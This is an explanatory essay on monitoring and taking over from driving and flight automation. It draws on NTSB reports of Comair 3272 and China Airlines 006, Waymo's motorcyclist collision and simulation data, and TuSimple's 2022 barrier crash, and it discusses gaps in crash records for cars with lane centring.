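The most detailed records of people who left automation on too long come from aviation. A flight recorder stores the position of the control wheel and the angle of the wings second by second, so investigators can reconstruct what an autopilot was correcting before the pilots knew anything was wrong. Car records are much less detailed. A well-known case of a harmful takeover on the road involves a test car with no reported fault.

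### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997 an Embraer EMB-120, a small twin-propeller airliner, was descending through cloud towards Detroit with its autopilot on. The plane rolled over and crashed, killing all 29 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice had probably formed on the front edges of the wings. In wind-tunnel tests, such ice was at most about 6 mm thick and felt like sandpaper. It adds drag and makes a wing stall, or abruptly lose lift, at a higher speed than usual. The pilots may not have been able to see the ice, and they did not mention it in the last five minutes of the cockpit recording.

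The aircraft's performance had been getting worse for more than four minutes while the autopilot made a series of descents, turns and speed changes, which made the decline hard to notice. Air traffic control then told the pilots to slow to 150 knots (278 km/h) and turn left. They selected the new heading, and the autopilot began the turn.

As the speed fell, the left wing lost more lift than the right. When the bank passed 20 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to stop the roll. For the next 14 seconds the wheel went further right while the aircraft banked further left. The pilots were attending to the low airspeed and added power. The right engine responded more strongly than the left, which pushed the aircraft further into the roll.

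At 45 degrees of bank the autopilot reached its limit and disconnected, which removed the correction it had been applying. In less than two seconds the bank went from 45 to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The pilots turned the wheel against the roll within a second. The recording ended 16 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall had started only after the plane was already out of control.

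As far as the recording shows, the pilots believed they were making a routine approach at a slightly low speed. The NTSB concludes that if they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the growing force needed on the wheel and sped up in time. Simulator tests support this. Until the autopilot disconnected, lowering the nose could have prevented the loss of control.

The NTSB also considered what would have happened if a pilot had kept a light grip on the wheel with the autopilot on. That pilot would have been more likely to notice the wheel moving against the turn, but could not have felt the force building up behind it. The movement was also small, no more than 10 degrees until about 8 seconds before the autopilot disconnected. This is mixed evidence for getting ready to take over with the automation engaged, because a driver holding the wheel can notice some of what the automation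 masks, but less than a driver who is steering.

The pilots of Westair 7233, another EMB-120, felt their aircraft shudder and switched off the autopilot before it had banked steeply. The aircraft rocked from side to side several times and dropped 600 feet (180 metres) below its assigned height, but they recovered. They had also switched on their de-icing equipment, which the Comair crew apparently had not, so the early takeover may not fully explain the recovery.

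The NTSB put most of the blame on the US aviation regulator, the FAA, for inadequate standards on flying in ice, and found that the autopilot had apparently worked as designed. That design was part of the problem, because the autopilot kept correcting until it reached its limit and then disconnected. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes a different approach that the FAA ordered for another aircraft, the Mitsubishi MU-2. Its autopilot has to disconnect before it can raise the nose far enough to cause a stall, so the pilot takes over while the aircraft is still flying normally. A lane-centring system could similarly alert the driver when it had used half its available torque.

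### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747SP with 274 people aboard was cruising at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) off California. Its outer right engine failed to speed up with the others and then lost thrust. The remaining engines pushed harder on the left than on the right, which turned and rolled the aircraft to the right.

Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, the movable panel on the tail fin. The autopilot could not use the rudder and could only roll the aircraft back to the left with the panels on the wings, up to a limit of about 23 degrees of control-wheel movement. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the positions of the wheel and the wings as the autopilot neared this limit.

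| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, autopilot disengaged | 64° right |

The airplane's wings hardly moved for more than a minute while the autopilot used up the control it had left. The control wheel then stayed at or near its limit for another 67 seconds before the captain took over.

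The captain said he felt nothing unusual when the engine failed to respond. He saw the airspeed falling, which was dangerous at that height, and believed this was the problem to solve. He told the flight engineer to restart the engine and the first officer to request a lower altitude, while he watched the airspeed indicator, which was right beside the instrument showing the bank. His hands weren't on the wheel, so he didn't notice how far the autopilot had turned it.

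The captain disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster, without having used the rudder. Over three or four seconds the wheel returned to the centre, removing the left correction, and then turned as far as 59 degrees to the right. The first officer told him the aircraft was banking right. They were in cloud, so the captain had only the instruments to tell him which way was up. He saw the horizon on his instrument swing to vertical and thought the instrument had failed, although the other two showed the same thing.

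The 747 rolled completely over and fell more than 31,000 feet (9,500 metres). The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft left the cloud and he could see the horizon. The dive tore large pieces from both sides of the tail, but only two people were seriously injured.

An earlier takeover would probably have prevented this. Losing one engine in cruise does not put a 747 in immediate danger, and the same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days without a serious incident. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the captain did not disengage the autopilot promptly.

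But he also took over badly. By 10:14:50 the autopilot could no longer hold the aircraft, so leaving it on would not have worked either. His training manual described a better sequence, in which the pilot uses the rudder until the wheel is almost centred, takes a firm hold, and only then disengages the autopilot. This removes most of the hidden force before the pilot takes over. The captain had to deal with all of it at once while concentrating on airspeed. A driver who switches off lane centring to deal with a speed problem, without noticing that it is steering hard against a soft tyre, would make much the same mistake.

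Leaving an autopilot on can free the crew to deal with a fault, which is a good reason to do it if somebody watches the autopilot. On this flight the captain could have asked the first officer to watch it, but he didn't. The NTSB also cites two DC-10s that overran runways after landing too fast. In both, the crews kept using an automatic throttle even though their instruments clearly showed that it was holding a speed well above the one they had set. One of these systems had recently malfunctioned.

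The same report also supports using the autopilot. After the dive, the crew switched it back on for the descent into San Francisco. It flew the damaged aircraft satisfactorily down to 2,500 feet, where they disengaged it for landing. By then they knew about the damage and had all four engines running.

### Where the comparison with a car fails

The China Airlines captain was high enough to have more than two minutes to recover from his mistake. The Comair crew, at 4,000 feet, was too low to recover from a much shorter period of confusion. The driver's case is closer to the Comair crew's, because a car in the middle of a motorway lane has less than a metre of space on each side.

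Pilots also have far more preparation than drivers. The captain of the 747 had flown over 15,000 hours and had dealt with a failed engine on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, while few motorists have ever practised with a failed tyre. The captain also had a first officer, who noticed the bank and told him. A driver travelling alone has nobody to point out that the steering wheel is off-centre.

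In other respects the driver is better off. They can usually see the road, so they don't need an instrument to tell which way the car is heading. They can also stop. A car with a damaged tyre becomes easier to control as it slows, whereas both aircraft became harder to control because wings and control surfaces work less well at low speed.

Accident reports are also a biased sample. They cover flights on which an autopilot could no longer correct for a fault, but contain little about flights on which it handled one safely. The two cases support monitoring the automation and taking over before it reaches its limit, but they can't show how often taking over at the first sign of trouble would be better.

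### Waymo and the motorcyclist

In October 2018 a test car from Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, was driving itself through Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), it was in the middle lane at about 21 mph (34 km/h). A car on the left began moving into the test car's lane to get round a lorry blocking two lanes. The test driver took control and steered right, into the path of a motorcycle overtaking at about 28 mph (45 km/h). The motorcycle collided with the car's right rear corner, and the rider reported injuries.

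The driver sensed a real hazard. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the driver reacted quickly to what he thought would be a collision but did not see the motorcyclist, who had just moved out from behind the car (CarsGuide, *How this self-driving car crash was actually a tick for autonomy*). Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes the crash as a manual collision.

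The automation had been working normally, as far as anyone has reported. The Vintagent's *Are Waymo Smarts Needed to Protect Motorcyclists* (2018) quotes Waymo's claim that the software had correctly predicted what both the other car and the motorcyclist would do. In the company's simulation, the self-driving system slowed, moved slightly to one side within its lane and avoided a collision.

The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) was sarcastic about this claim. It said evasive action was a little odd at such a low speed unless the other car had been about to drive straight into the Waymo, in which case slowing and moving slightly might not have been enough.

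Waymo's claim is plausible, since a car with rear-facing sensors can track a motorcycle that a driver looking left has missed. But Waymo had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison is also narrow, because the driver could have taken over and braked in his lane, which is roughly what the software did in the simulation. The collision happened because he changed lanes without knowing what was there, and a motorist startled by a pull to the left could do the same.

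### What Waymo's simulations found in 6.1 million miles

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all at Waymo, asked the same question about many more takeovers. They analysed 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with trained drivers at the wheel. The total includes 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

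After a driver took over, Waymo simulated where the car would have gone if the driver had left the automation on. The simulation ran the same software version that had been in the car, starting from the car's recorded position and speed and using its recorded sensor data. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, a second model estimated how a person would have braked or swerved in response. This step is necessary because people react to what the car does. For example, if a test driver cancels unnecessary braking, the driver behind doesn't need to slow down, but would have needed to if the car had kept braking.

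Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Even a pedestrian walking into a stopped car counted as a contact.

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

The simulated column is evidence for taking over. According to Waymo's own models, its drivers prevented 27 contacts and made two others less severe. In one case, a car was coming towards the Waymo at night on the wrong side of the road. The simulated Waymo stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h). In four other cases, the simulated Waymo turned right across the path of a vehicle trying to pass it on the right.

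Schwall and colleagues also report that more than 99.9% of takeovers would have led to no contact if the driver had left the automation on. This figure includes every occasion on which the automation went off, and they say that only a tiny fraction of these had anything to do with safety, so it doesn't show how often safety-related takeovers are unnecessary. If 29 simulated contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. If 1% of 29,000 were for safety, then 29 out of 290, or one in ten, would have prevented a contact or made it milder. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, because the paper does not give the number of safety-related takeovers.

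The tally also doesn't separate contacts that a takeover caused, like the one with the motorcyclist. So it can show some of the benefit of taking over, but not the net benefit.

A company's simulation of its own software has other limits, and Schwall and colleagues state several of them. Their models of human behaviour are proprietary and produce a single response to each situation, whereas a real driver's response can vary, for example if the driver is looking at a phone. The researchers call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". The same caution applies to Waymo's claim about the motorcyclist two years earlier. The mileage was also too low to support conclusions about severe crashes.

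Waymo also chose drivers with good records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect them to be better at avoiding collisions than people driving normally, so the 27 prevented contacts are weak evidence of how well a motorist supervising lane centring would do. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and the contacts arose from traffic rather than from failed tyres or brakes.

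Both Waymo records describe software from 2018 and 2019, and later versions might do better or worse in the same situations.

### TuSimple's swerve into a barrier

In the Waymo collision, the driver caused harm by leaving a lane that the automation would have kept to. In April 2022 a self-driving lorry belonging to TuSimple, a US company, was travelling at about 65 mph (105 km/h) on a motorway near Tucson, Arizona, when the automation suddenly steered it left into a concrete barrier. The safety driver reacted quickly but could not prevent the crash.

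An internal TuSimple report, which later became public, traced the swerve to an old steering command. The people in the cab had tried to engage the automation before it had restarted properly, and it carried out a left-turn command from about two and a half minutes earlier. The company blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected that a self-driving system should not engage in that state or obey such an old command. Their objection is persuasive, because a simple check on the command's age would have prevented the turn whatever the people in the cab had done.

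Leaving the automation on would have kept the lorry turning, so the crash is not evidence against taking over. It does show how little a takeover can do about a sudden steering error. A lorry 2.6 metres wide in a lane 3.7 metres wide has 0.55 metres to spare on each side. At an illustrative sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², it reaches the line in about 0.7 seconds. Even the trained drivers in manufacturers' records took 1.14 seconds on average to take over.

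### The missing road case

None of these cases involves a car with a broken part. There seems to be no well-documented public case in which investigators confirmed that a tyre, brake, steering or suspension component failed in a road car while Level 2 or Level 3 automation was steering. Such failures have very probably happened, given how many cars have lane centring and how often tyres fail, but they are hard to identify in crash data.

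One reason is that a report may record only who was driving at the moment of impact. Waymo's form for the motorcycle collision has a tick beside "Conventional Mode", although the driver had taken over just before the crash. A crash after lane centring disengages because of a soft tyre could also look like ordinary manual driving. A 2021 NHTSA order partly addressed this by requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes if the automation had been on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. That would cover a crash right after a sudden disengagement, but not one in which a driver took over a damaged car and lost control a minute later.

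The failed part can also be hard to identify. A tyre that is flat after a car hits a barrier may have burst before the impact or because of it. Comair investigators could not test the wrecked autopilot, so they used the flight recorder data to determine that it had apparently operated normally. Many cars' crash recorders keep only the last few seconds before an impact. On China Airlines 006, a recording that short would have shown the 747 already banking steeply, but not the minute when the autopilot held it almost level.

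An owner who complains of a detached suspension link, as in the Tesla cases NHTSA is examining, may have a repair bill that proves the part failed. But without the car's logs, the complaint doesn't prove that lane centring was steering at the time.

Crash records leave out many minor crashes and the faults that end safely. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes causing only property damage are never reported to the police. Suppose a tyre goes soft in 1,000 cars with lane centring on, and ten of them crash. A crash database would contain only those ten cases, so it wouldn't show whether the other 990 drivers stopped safely with the automation's help or only because they took over early. If eight of the ten drivers who crashed had taken over just before the impact, a count by driving mode would also list those eight crashes under manual driving, even if the automation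 had hidden the fault until it was too late.

Manufacturers may already hold better evidence. A car that sends data back to its maker could record each low-pressure warning that appears while lane centring is on, how hard the system was steering, when the driver took over and whether the car stayed in its lane. Those records would include safe stops as well as crashes.
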